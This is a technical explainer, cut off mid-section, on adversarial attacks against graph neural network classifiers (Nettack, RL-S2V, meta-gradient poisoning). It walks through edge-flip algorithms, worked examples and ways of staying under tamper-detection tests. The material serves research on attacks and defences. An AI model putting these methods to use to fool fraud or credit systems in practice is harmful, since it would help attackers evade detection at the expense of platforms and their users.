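# Nettack, RL-S2V and meta-gradient poisoning: attacks on graph neural networks trained with few labels

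## Node classification from a few labels, and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data made up of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. One of its most common uses is node classification, in which the model is given the classes of a few nodes and predicts the rest. Banks, shops and social platforms hold such data, and some of their users profit from wrong predictions. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of credit scoring. A person with many high-credit contacts tends to look creditworthy, so a fraudster has a reason to collect such contacts on Facebook or LinkedIn.

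Research on attacks of this kind against graph neural networks began in 2018. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which alters the prediction for one chosen node. Dai and colleagues followed with RL-S2V, which learns by trial and error which edges to change. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, then lowered a model's accuracy over a whole graph by tampering with its training data. All three attacks exploit how these models pass information along edges.

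### The graph and the model

In a citation network, each node is a paper, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and a paper's class is its topic, such as neural networks or probabilistic models. Two matrices hold everything except the topics. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each of the N papers, and its entry A(u, v) is 1 if an edge joins papers u and v and 0 if not. Researchers usually ignore which paper cited the other, so A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has a row for each paper and a column for each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 where the paper uses the word. A small labelled set, V_L, contains the papers whose topics are available to the model.

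The standard model for this task in early 2018 was the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, had proposed. They trained it with 20 labelled papers per topic. On the Cora citation network that meant 140 papers out of 2,708, and on the larger Pubmed network 60 out of 19,717. (They used another 500 labels to tune settings such as the size of the network, so the supply was not quite as meagre as it sounds.) The two-layer version is

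Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

and it is easiest to read from the inside out. Multiplying X by the weight matrix W₁ turns each paper's word list into a short row of numbers, 16 of them in the citation experiments. Multiplying by Â replaces each paper's row with a weighted sum of its own row and those of its neighbours. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second weight matrix, W₂, turns the result into one score per topic, the second Â mixes those scores among neighbours again, and softmax converts each paper's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only W₁ and W₂.

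The mixing matrix Â comes straight from the graph:

Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2)

Adding the identity matrix I links every paper to itself (a self-loop), so that its own words count too. The diagonal matrix D holds each paper's link count d, including the self-loop. The weight between linked papers u and v is 1/√(d(u) d(v)), which keeps heavily cited papers from dominating the rest. A paper with three neighbours has a count of 4 and gives its own row a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has a count of 2 and gets a weight of about 0.35, while a neighbour with 15 links to other papers has a count of 16 and gets 0.125. These weights don't depend on whether a citation makes sense, so a GCN can't learn to discount a suspicious neighbour.

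Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up, over the labelled papers only, how little probability the model gives to the right topic:

L = − Σ ln Z(v, c(v)), summed over v in V_L

where c(v) is the known topic of paper v. The unlabelled papers have no term in this sum, but their words still enter it, because Â mixes them into the predictions for labelled papers nearby.

Using the edges improves accuracy. On Cora, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy for the GCN and 55.1% for the same network without Â, which uses only the words. The gap was slightly smaller on Citeseer (70.3% against 46.5%) and much smaller on Pubmed (79.0% against 71.4%). Depth alone contributes much less. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that adding the graph to a one-layer network raised accuracy from 53% to 71%, and a second graph layer raised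 it to 80%, while a second layer without the graph added about three points.

Mixing helps because papers mostly cite papers on the same topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily; in heterophilous graphs, linked nodes mostly belong to different classes. Under homophily, a neighbour's words are extra evidence about a paper's topic, so a false link adds misleading evidence.

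### How far one edge reaches

Suppose an attacker adds an edge between papers m and n. Each paper's link count goes up by one, which changes every entry of Â that involves m or n, not just the entry for the new edge. The first layer therefore produces different numbers for m, n and all their neighbours, and the second layer passes those differences one step further. With the weights held fixed, the new edge can alter predictions only for papers within two steps of m or n.

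An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a paper without changing its words or its own citations. Zügner and Günnemann attribute this to the dependence between nodes in a graph, whereas most work on attacks assumes that data points are independent.

If the victim, the model under attack, trains after the change, the effect is no longer limited to two steps. Changing an edge near some labelled papers alters their predictions and therefore the loss, so training settles on different values of W₁ and W₂, the weights used for every prediction in the graph.

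### Test nodes that take part in training

In the citation task, the unlabelled papers that the model must classify are already in A and X during training, with their citations and words but not their topics. This is called transductive learning, and it differs from most machine learning, where the test examples arrive after training. In the inductive alternative, the model must classify nodes that join the graph later.

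Security researchers sort attacks by timing. An evasion attack changes the data after training, when the model is fixed, while a poisoning attack changes them before training. The difference is clear when the training and test sets are separate, but here they are parts of the same graph. Adding a fake citation to a test paper therefore also changes the training data if the model's owner trains or retrains afterwards. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues considered a fixed model unrealistic. They tested Nettack on both fixed and retrained models, and reported mostly the results with retraining.

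Later work found a deeper problem with evasion in the transductive setting. The victim model is trained on the clean graph, so it could store that graph and ignore the attacker's version. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler et al., 2023) proved that this gives perfect robustness without reducing accuracy. It also showed that memorisation can happen by accident, when a flexible model trained on attacked graphs and a first model's predictions for the unlabelled nodes in effect memorised those predictions and kept almost constant accuracy under severe attack.

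This undermines claims for defences more than claims for attacks, because an ordinary GCN stores no copy of the clean graph. It does not affect poisoning, because the victim never sees the clean graph. Later papers use different settings. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, run their main tests inductively, whereas Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, keep the transductive setting and measure each attack before and after retraining.

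### The attacker's problem

These attacks mostly work by flipping edges, which means adding or removing them. A budget, Δ, caps the number of flips, on the assumption that a large change would attract notice. The budget can be large for an attack on the whole graph. Gosch and colleagues point out that a budget of 5% of the edges allows hundreds of flips in a graph whose nodes have fewer than six edges on average, enough to replace many neighbourhoods completely unless each node also has its own limit.

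Poisoning is then a problem on two levels. Write G for the clean graph, G′ for the attacked one and θ for the model's weights. The attacker wants to

choose G′ within the budget to minimise L_atk(G′, θ′), where θ′ is the θ that minimises L_train(G′, θ)

At the inner level, the victim trains on the attacked graph G′, unaware of the attack. The attacker works at the outer level, and the attack's success depends on the resulting model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) fits evasion into the same formula by having the victim train on G instead of G′. The weights then no longer depend on the attacker's choice, so the search no longer includes the inner level.

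L_atk represents the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, it is usually some form of one node's classification margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is negative, the model misclassifies the node. In a global attack, L_atk represents accuracy over all the unlabelled nodes, which is a problem because the attacker doesn't have their labels either.

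An attacker can't try every combination of edge flips because there are too many. Cora-ML, a citation graph that all the Munich group's attack papers use, has 2,810 nodes and so about 3.9 million possible flips, one for each pair of nodes. There are about 7.8 trillion ways to choose two flips and roughly 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five. A global budget of 5% of the edges allows 399 flips, and the number of ways to choose those has more than 1,700 digits. Restricting the search to flips that touch one target node still leaves about 10¹⁵ sets of five.

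For poisoning, each candidate requires a new training run. Kipf and Welling reported four seconds for one run on Cora, a graph of similar size. At that speed, testing each flip on its own would take half a year, and testing every pair of flips would take about a million years.

### Why the gradient can mislead

If the entries of A could take any value between 0 and 1, one backward pass through the network would give the slope of the loss with respect to every entry. The attacker could then flip the edge with the steepest slope in a useful direction. Attacks on images work in much the same way, by slightly changing pixel values along the gradient.

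But a slope describes the effect of a very small change, and flips are not small. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ReLU alone. As ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, its output also rises by 1, but software sets the slope at exactly 0 to zero, so an estimate based on that slope would be no change. The normalisation in Â is also nonlinear. Between two papers with no other links, an edge of strength a gets the weight a/(1 + a). The slope at a = 0 is 1, so the gradient estimate for the full edge is a weight of 1, while the actual weight is 1/2.

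The gradient for an edge flip sometimes has the wrong sign, which is more serious than an error in size that leaves the ranking of edges unchanged. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true change in loss and found flips where the two had opposite signs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled edges around each node in Cora-ML and found several such cases for every node.

*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) also describes a second fault in using gradients to choose edge flips: two flips that each lower the loss can raise it when made together. The gradient treats each flip as if it were the only one, but in a two-layer network the state of one edge alters the gradient on another that shares a node with it. One remedy is to recompute the gradient after every flip. This accounts for changes caused by earlier flips, but it still cannot detect two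 flips that work only when made together.

Gradients can still be useful. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared their own gradient-free search with PR-BCD, a strong gradient-based attack from 2021, on single targets. PR-BCD did better with a budget of one flip but worse with two or more. With up to ten flips on Cora-ML, it failed on 16 nodes, while the search failed on 2. We would expect this pattern if interactions between edges are the main problem for gradient-based attacks, though the search also runs the model many more times.

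### What the attacker knows

Papers in this field classify attackers as white-box, gray-box or black-box by what they know, and the scheme in Jin and colleagues is typical. A white-box attacker has the graph, the training labels and the victim model's weights. A gray-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model, so it trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim and uses it to plan the flips. Nettack and the meta-gradient attack both use a simplified, linear GCN as the surrogate. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but can see the graph and query the victim model.

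Dai and colleagues divide the query setting further. The victim model may return its confidence in each prediction or only the predicted class. In their most restricted setting, the attacker may query the model on some examples and must then attack others without querying the model on them.

Neither the gray-box nor the black-box attacker needs strictly less than the other, since the first needs labels to train its surrogate and the second needs to query the victim. Which is more realistic depends on the case. A fraudster can often observe how a platform treats an account but seldom has the platform's training labels. With published benchmark data, an attacker often has the labels but can seldom observe the victim's predictions. Knowledge of the graph itself may also be partial, and both Zügner and colleagues and Zügner and Günnemann tested attackers who see only part of it.

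### Three recurring datasets

Many studies use the same small graphs. The sizes below come from Zügner and Günnemann and describe the largest connected part of each graph, the only part that they and the Nettack paper use. The average number of links is calculated from the first two columns.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Average links per node | Word features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | 2,879 | 7 |
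| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | none | 2 |

Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks. Cora-ML is a different graph from the Cora used in the GCN experiments, and the full Citeseer has 3,327 nodes, so accuracies from different papers are not always comparable. PolBlogs is a network of links between political blogs from around the 2004 US election. It has no word features, so a model can use only the links. It is also far denser than the other two, so a single flip changes less than a twentieth of a typical blog's neighbourhood, compared with a quarter of a typical Citeseer paper's.

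## May 2018: Nettack flips edges by their effect on one node's margin

Nettack changes the predicted class of one chosen node by altering a few edges or features near it. Zügner and colleagues released it in May 2018 and presented it that August at KDD, a data-mining conference in London, where it won the best research paper award. The method depends on replacing the GCN with a linear model, which lets the attacker find the exact effect of any single edge flip with a short calculation instead of estimating it from a gradient.

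### Targets and attacker nodes

The target is the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change. The attacker nodes are the ones the attacker controls. The attacker can flip an edge only if at least one of its endpoints is an attacker node, and can change features only on attacker nodes.

In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. Zügner and colleagues give the examples of a website owner who rewrites the site's content and a user who buys followers. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, so the attacker must work through other nodes, for instance by hijacking the accounts of the target's friends. Influencer attacks matter because an attacker may well have access to a few accounts but not to the target's.

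The budget Δ covers edge flips and feature changes together, and each counts as one. Within that budget, the attacker looks for the altered graph that maximises

max over c ≠ c_old of ln Z\*(t, c) − ln Z\*(t, c_old)

where t is the target, c_old is its original class and Z\* is the output of a GCN trained on the altered graph. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, measured in log-probabilities, so a positive value means that the model misclassifies t. Since Z\* depends on training, this is the two-level problem again, and testing each candidate with a new training run would take far too long.

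### A linear stand-in for the GCN

Zügner and colleagues avoid those training runs with a surrogate, which they made by removing the ReLU from the two-layer GCN. With no ReLU between them, the two weight matrices merge into one:

Z′ = softmax( Â Â X W₁ W₂ ) = softmax( Â² X W )

The product XW gives each node one score per class, based only on its own features. Multiplying by Â² then mixes those scores with the scores of nodes up to two steps away. Softmax exponentiates a node's scores and divides them by their total, but that total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. The attacker can therefore ignore softmax and use the surrogate loss

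L_s = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW](t, c) − [Â²XW](t, c_old)

which is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the original class. It is negative while the surrogate still assigns t to its original class, and the attacker tries to raise it above zero.

The attacker trains the surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps W fixed while choosing what to change. But the victim trains on the altered graph and may learn different weights. Zügner and colleagues acknowledged this in a 2019 summary of their work, explaining that fixing the weights makes the problem easier to optimise.

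### One change at a time

Even with fixed weights there are too many combinations of changes to try, so Nettack is greedy. In each round it computes the surrogate loss for every permitted edge flip and feature change, makes the change that gives the highest loss, and repeats from the new graph. It continues until the budget runs out, even if the surrogate misclassifies the target sooner, so any remaining changes push the loss further above zero.

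A five-node graph, small enough to check by hand, has edges t–a, a–b and x–y. There are two classes, A and B, and a single number per node replaces XW: the node's score for B minus its score for A. This number is −1 for t, a and b, and +1 for x and y. The surrogate loss for t is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights from t's row of Â².

With self-loops counted, t has 2 links, a has 3 and b has 2. The weights in t's row are 0.417 for t, 0.340 for a and 0.167 for b, so the loss starts at −0.924. A direct attacker has four possible flips in each round, one for each of the other nodes. The table gives the loss after each flip, leaving aside feature changes and the tests for suspicious changes described below.

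| Graph before the flip | Loss before | Flip t–x | Flip t–y | Flip t–a | Flip t–b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.924 | −0.333 | −0.333 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| t–x added | −0.333 | −0.924 | −0.070 | +0.090 | −0.555 |
| t–x added, t–a deleted | +0.090 | −1.000 | +0.333 | −0.333 | −0.333 |

In the first round, adding t–x and adding t–y tie for best. If the attacker adds t–x, the best second flip is to delete t–a, which raises the loss to +0.090, and the surrogate misclassifies t. If the budget allows a third flip, adding t–y raises the loss to +0.333.

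Deleting t–a first would have hurt the attack. It leaves t with no neighbours, so t's own score gets a weight of 1 and the loss falls by 0.076 to −1. Once t–x is in place, the same deletion raises the loss by 0.424. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* described how one flip can alter the gradient for another, and the exact effects interact in the same way here. Nettack rescores the candidate changes after each one it makes, but it doesn't evaluate two changes together. It succeeds here because adding t–x helps the attack by itself.

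This dependence also complicates later attempts to rate individual links. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for paying too little attention to the strength of each change, and proposes a measure called noise for each adversarial link. Nettack scores every candidate link, but each score applies only to the graph as it stands in that round.

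Influencer attacks are harder even in this small graph. If the attacker controls only a, one new edge a–x raises the loss to −0.663, about half the gain from adding t–x. The highest loss from any combination of edge flips at a is −0.436, which requires adding a–x and a–y and deleting a–b. The target's own score still has a large weight, and the scores of x and y reach the target only through a.

### Computing the effect of a flip

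The surrogate loss depends on the graph only through t's row of Â². Each entry of Â² has a simple form if every node counts as its own neighbour:

[Â²](u, v) = (1/√(d(u) d(v))) × Σ 1/d(k), summed over every node k linked to both u and v

The entry for u and v is 1/√(d(u) d(v)) times a sum over the two-step routes from u to v, where each route contributes 1 divided by the link count of its middle node. Flipping an edge m–n changes the link counts of m and n and may open or close routes through them, but it doesn't affect routes through other nodes. To update an entry, the attacker multiplies it by the old √(d(u) d(v)), subtracts the old contributions of routes through m and n, adds the new ones, and divides by the new √(d(u) d(v)). Zügner and colleagues prove an equivalent formula that lists the self-loop terms separately.

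The weight that t gives itself in the five-node graph is an easy check. Before the attack, the routes from t back to t go through t (1/2) and a (1/3), for a sum of 5/6. Dividing by t's link count of 2 gives a weight of 0.417. Adding t–x raises the link counts of both t and x to 3 and creates a new route through x. The routes through t, a and x now contribute 1/3 each, for a sum of 1, and dividing by t's new link count of 3 gives a weight of 1/3.

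An update takes the same small number of operations regardless of the graph's size, and only nodes within two hops of t have nonzero entries in t's row. Multiplying the updated row by XW, which edge flips don't change, gives the new class scores.

Features are easier still, because the scores are linear in X. If c is the strongest wrong class at the moment, adding feature i to node u changes the loss by

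[Â²](t, u) × ( W(i, c) − W(i, c_old) )

and removing the feature changes it by the same amount in the other direction. A gradient is exact here, since a straight line describes a linear function perfectly. The one exception is a change that makes a different wrong class the strongest. The formula then understates the new loss, because it still uses the score of c.

The total running time is of the order of

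Δ × |𝒜| × ( N × h + D )

where |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes, h the number of nodes within two steps of the target and D the number of features. In a direct attack on Cora-ML, each round has up to 2,809 edge flips and 2,879 feature changes to score. With five attacker nodes, the number of candidates is about five times as large. In their timing tests, Zügner and colleagues found that the running time grew linearly with the number of edge changes and the number of attacker nodes. They scored the candidates one after another, though nothing prevents an attacker from scoring them in parallel.

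### Where the gradient points the wrong way

Computing the exact score of each flip avoids the sign errors described earlier. In two of the plots Zügner and colleagues published, the straight line predicted by the gradient sloped the wrong way.

The link t–a in the five-node graph has the same problem. Its strength w is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it doesn't. At w = 1 the slope of the loss is −0.065, so the gradient predicts that deleting the link will raise the loss from −0.924 to −0.859. In fact the loss falls to −1. It is highest, at about −0.902, when the link has roughly half strength, but an edge in this graph can only be present or absent. Nettack correctly scores the deletion as lowering the loss, while an attacker that relied on the gradient would expect it to help.

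### The test on degrees

An attacker can stay within the budget and still make changes that look odd. People can't inspect a graph with thousands of nodes by eye as they can an image, so Zügner and colleagues added two tests that every altered graph must pass.

One test concerns degrees, a node's degree being its number of edges. In many real graphs, most nodes have few edges and a few have very many, roughly following a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). The test compares the degrees before and after the attack and asks whether one power law describes both lists about as well as two separate ones. It starts by estimating the exponent from the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum, d_min:

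α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( d(i) / (d_min − 1/2) )

It then computes a log-likelihood l, which measures how well a power law fits a list of degrees. The corrected version is

l = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) Σ ln d(i)

The attacker evaluates l for the clean graph's degrees, for the altered graph's degrees and for the two lists combined, each with its own α. The test statistic is

Λ = 2 × ( l(clean) + l(altered) − l(combined) )

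and an edge flip is allowed only if Λ stays below about 0.004. A flip changes just two degrees, so the attacker can update n and the sum of logarithms in constant time and test every candidate cheaply.

The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which Λ follows for large samples when both lists come from the same power law. In 95% of such cases, Λ would exceed 0.004. Zügner and colleagues chose such a low value because they reasoned that someone looking for tampering would rather raise many false alarms than miss a real attack.

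However, that 95% applies to two independent samples, and the altered graph is almost a copy of the clean one. Their degrees agree far more closely than those of independent samples would, so the threshold is less strict than it sounds. Suppose a graph has 2,000 nodes of degree 2 or more and an exponent of 2, and the attacker links a target of degree 4 to six more nodes, each also of degree 4. The target's degree rises to 10, but Λ is only about 0.0017. Because the test covers the whole graph, it can miss a large change at one node. An operator who kept a record of individual accounts would be much more likely to notice the change.

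### A sign error in the log-likelihood

The KDD version of the paper has a plus sign before the last term of l, but the minus in the formula above is correct. Under a power law, high degrees are less likely than low ones, so a larger sum of logarithms has to reduce the likelihood. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the source of the estimate for α, also has a minus before the sum of logarithms in its log-likelihood for whole-number data.

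The mistake probably came from Bessi (2015), *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, which Zügner and colleagues cite for the test. Bessi's likelihood divides by each value raised to the power α + 1, so its logarithm should subtract (α + 1) times the sum of the values' logarithms, but the formula on the next line adds it. Zügner and colleagues published an erratum and corrected both the online paper and their code in December 2021. GreatX, a separate software library for attacks on graphs, contains two versions of the test, one of which still has the wrong sign.

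The effect on the results is probably small, and it works against the attacker. With d_min set to 2, as in GreatX, the wrong sign makes Λ larger for the same small change in degrees, by a factor of about 2.2 when α is 2 and 2.6 when α is 3. A version with the error therefore rejects flips that the corrected test would allow. If the 2018 experiments ran on the uncorrected code, Nettack was working under a tighter limit than its designers intended. (The six new links in the example above would give about 0.0037 and still pass.)

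Correcting the sign does not make the test exact. Bessi's likelihood is for a continuous power law that falls as x^(−(α + 1)), but the estimate of α is for one that falls as x^(−α), so the exponent in the likelihood is too high by one. The estimate is also approximate, and Clauset and colleagues found it accurate to about 1% only when the minimum value is around 6 or more. It is safer to treat 0.004 as a practical cap on how far the degrees may drift than as a probability of detection.

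### The test on words

The other test applies to features, which are words in the citation graphs. Nettack can always remove a word, because that can't create a strange combination, but it can add one only if the word fits with those already in the paper.

The rule uses a second graph, in which the nodes are words and an edge joins two words that occur together in at least one paper. Start from a random word in paper u and move to a random neighbour in this graph. The probability of arriving at word i is

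p(i | S) = (1/|S|) × Σ E(i, j)/d(j), summed over the words j in S

where S is the set of words originally in u, E(i, j) is 1 if words i and j have occurred together, and d(j) is the number of words that have occurred with j. A word that has occurred with everything in S gets the highest possible value. Zügner and colleagues allow an addition if its probability is more than half that maximum.

Suppose a paper contains only "bayesian", which has occurred with 10 other words, and "results", which has occurred with 1,000. The maximum score is (1/10 + 1/1,000)/2, or 0.0505, so a new word needs more than 0.02525. A word that has occurred with "bayesian" but never with "results" scores 0.05 and passes, while one that has occurred only with "results" scores 0.0005 and fails. Specific words count for much more than common ones, which is sensible because sharing a paper with a common word is weak evidence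 about a topic.

The rule changed which words Nettack chose. In neural-network papers, the words it added or removed most often included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference" with the rule, and "efforts", "david" and "family" without it. "Probabilistic" already occurred 25 times in papers of that class, while "david" did not occur at all. However, the rule compares each added word only with the paper's original words, so an attacker can add two words that have never occurred together as long as each fits the original words.

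### How the experiments worked

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They used the labels of 20% of the nodes, half to train the surrogate and half to decide when to stop training. They made five random splits of each graph and, in each split, attacked 40 test nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly. They chose half of these nodes at random and the rest for their very large or very small margins. They set the budget to the target's degree plus 2 because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. For influencer attacks, they picked five attacker nodes at random from the target's neighbourhood.

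They first attacked the surrogate itself. On Cora-ML, a direct attack needed about three changes on average to make it misclassify a target. Changing edges had more effect than changing words, and changing both worked best. The attack still succeeded when its changes had to pass the two tests for suspicious changes. Without the degree test, Λ kept growing as the number of flips increased.

The main experiments used three victims, each trained on the altered graph: an ordinary GCN, Column Network and DeepWalk. Column Network is another neural network that combines information from neighbours. DeepWalk learns node embeddings, short vectors that describe each node's position in the graph, and a simple classifier then predicts classes from them. It learns the embeddings from the edges alone, without labels or features, so only edge flips can affect it. For each attack, Zügner and colleagues retrained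 the victim ten times.

The Nettack paper compared its attack with two simpler direct attacks. A gradient attack chose edges by the slope of the loss, and a random attack linked the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The table shows the share of targets that the retrained victim still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Data and victim | No attack | Nettack, direct | Gradient | Random edges | Nettack, influencer |
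|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer, Column Network | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
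| PolBlogs, Column Network | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The figures for unattacked graphs follow the conference poster by Zügner and colleagues. The paper gives the same numbers but seems to have swapped Column Network and DeepWalk in that row. In the paper's order, DeepWalk would classify 63% of the PolBlogs targets correctly before the influencer attack and 91% after it. The conference slides also support the poster's order, since they put DeepWalk at 83.8% on the unattacked Cora-ML graph.

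### What the results show about exact scores

Direct attacks on the GCN almost always succeed. On Cora-ML, Nettack cuts the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 90% to 1%. Exact scoring doesn't explain all of this drop, because the gradient attack cuts accuracy to 3%. Over 200 attacks, the difference is about three or four targets. The gradient attack changed only edges, while Nettack could also change words.

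PolBlogs is better evidence for exact scoring. It has no word features, so both methods could only flip edges. Nettack left 6% of the targets correctly classified, while the gradient attack left 41%. The gradient attack did slightly worse than adding random links to the other class, which left 36%. A typical blog has 27 links, so the budgets were much larger than on the citation graphs. Errors in the gradient may have accumulated over those longer attacks, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

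Influencer attacks are much weaker. On Cora-ML, carefully chosen changes at five other nodes left the GCN with 67% of the targets correct, compared with 61% for random edges attached directly to the target. On PolBlogs, influencer attacks had almost no effect on DeepWalk. This weakness fits the five-node example, where the target kept a large weight on its own score. In a dense graph, five attacker nodes are also a small part of the neighbourhood.

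Column Network's accuracy on the PolBlogs targets before the influencer attack is uncertain. According to the poster, it was 63% before the attack and 62% after, so the attack had almost no effect. In the 2019 summary, Zügner and colleagues gave 82% before the attack and the same 62% after, which would be a drop of 20 points.

### Attacking with part of the graph

The main experiments assume that the attacker can see the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also ran Nettack on pieces of Cora-ML. They grew each piece from the target node, adding its neighbours, then the neighbours of those nodes, until it reached a chosen size. They trained the surrogate on that piece alone, chose the changes there, copied them to the full graph and trained a GCN on the result.

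A direct attack still did serious damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, although it needed more changes than with full knowledge. An influencer attack needed about 75% of the graph. The direct result is plausible because the surrogate loss depends only on nodes within two steps of the target, and the visible part of the graph, which is centred on the target, includes those nodes first. The attacker mainly loses training data for W and a choice of distant nodes to link to. The experiment doesn't cover an attacker who sees a random 10% of the edges, who would be in a worse position.

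### Fixed weights against a victim that retrains

Nettack chooses its changes by their effect on a linear model with weights learned from the clean graph. This shortcut needs some justification, because the victim model is usually nonlinear and learns its weights from the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues warn in their slides that retraining can restore the original predictions.

The best evidence for the surrogate comes from Cora-ML, where Zügner and colleagues attacked both a GCN that kept its original weights and one that was retrained. Almost every target of a direct attack was misclassified even after retraining, and they concluded that the surrogate was a good enough approximation. Influencer attacks also worked in both settings, though less often.

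There are good reasons to expect this for direct attacks. The target is an unlabelled node, so training never pushes the model to classify it correctly. The attack also changes very little of the training data. A target with six edges has a budget of eight flips, about 0.1% of the edges in Cora-ML. Among labelled nodes, these flips can affect predictions only for those within two steps, so the weights should barely change. But the target's altered neighbourhood remains in Â whatever weights the victim model learns.

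The five-node graph is an extreme case of this. Suppose b and y are the labelled nodes, and each node has a single feature, −1 or +1, so that W is one number. The surrogate learns a positive W because that classifies b and y correctly. After the attack, b's weighted sum is still negative and y's is still positive, so a retrained surrogate again learns a positive W. Retraining can therefore change the size of t's score but not its new sign, and t stays misclassified. A real model has thousands of weights and can shift the balance between features, so it has more room to recover.

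Nettack also uses its whole budget, which helps the attack survive retraining. If three changes are enough to fool the surrogate and the budget is eight, the other five increase the error, so the attack can still work when the victim's weights differ somewhat from the surrogate's. The high success rate after retraining therefore depends partly on a large budget. If an attacker stopped as soon as the surrogate failed, the retrained model would probably classify more targets correctly.

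Nettack was less effective against Column Network, which still classified 17% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on PolBlogs, compared with 1% and 6% for the GCN. All these models were retrained, so retraining alone can't explain the difference. The surrogate is a simplified GCN, so its scores are presumably a better guide to a GCN than to a network that combines neighbours differently.

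Fixing the weights also means that Nettack cannot find some attacks. A flip more than two steps from the target has no effect on the surrogate loss, even if it would corrupt the victim's training and so change the weights used for every node. This limitation matters little when the attacker wants to change one prediction with a few flips, but it is serious when the goal is to lower accuracy across the whole graph. For that goal, Zügner and Günnemann stopped treating the weights as fixed and used meta-gradients to attack the training process.

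## June 2018: RL-S2V learns which edges to change by Q-learning

RL-S2V learns by trial and error on the victim model. The attacker submits altered graphs to the trained model, observes its predictions and learns which changes cause mistakes. Nettack, by contrast, needs training labels because it plans its changes on a surrogate. Dai and colleagues developed RL-S2V in parallel with Nettack, released it in June 2018 and presented it the following month at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm. Jin and colleagues identify it as the first attack on graph data to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

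### What the attacker may ask and change

Dai and colleagues also proposed two methods, GradArgmax and GeneticAlg, for attackers with more access to the victim, and they tested random changes. The four settings below are ordered from most access to least.

| Setting | What the attacker gets from the victim | Methods for this setting |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including gradients | GradArgmax |
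| Practical black-box, with confidence | The probability of each class | GeneticAlg, RL-S2V |
| Practical black-box, labels only | The predicted class | RL-S2V, random changes |
| Restricted black-box | Predictions for some examples, but none for the ones under attack | RL-S2V, random changes |

In every setting, the attacker has to fool the victim without changing the right answer. Where an exact rule gives the right answer, the attacker can check each change against it. Where there is no such rule, Dai and colleagues cap the number of changes at m and allow them only between nodes at most b steps apart. They give the example of a friendship network, where adding many friends quickly or befriending someone with no friends in common looks suspicious. The victim ignores any change that breaks the rules.

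### States, actions and a reward at the end

Reinforcement learning usually starts by describing the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the possible situations), actions (the moves available in each state), the state that each action leads to, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the attacker can ignore how the graph reached its current state.

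In RL-S2V, a state consists of the target node c and the graph as altered so far. An action adds or deletes one edge. An episode starts from the clean graph and ends after exactly m changes. If fewer are enough, the attacker can use the rest on dummy edges. The reward is zero until the end of the episode, when the attacker gets +1 if the victim misclassifies c and −1 if it doesn't. An attacker who can see the victim's confidence may instead use the victim's loss on c as the final reward, which also gives credit for near misses.

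The reward depends on the true class of c, so the attacker needs correct labels for the nodes it practises on, but not for the victim's training set. Later papers changed the reward. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added a small penalty for every step, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) replaced the true label with the victim's original prediction.

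### How Q-learning values a change

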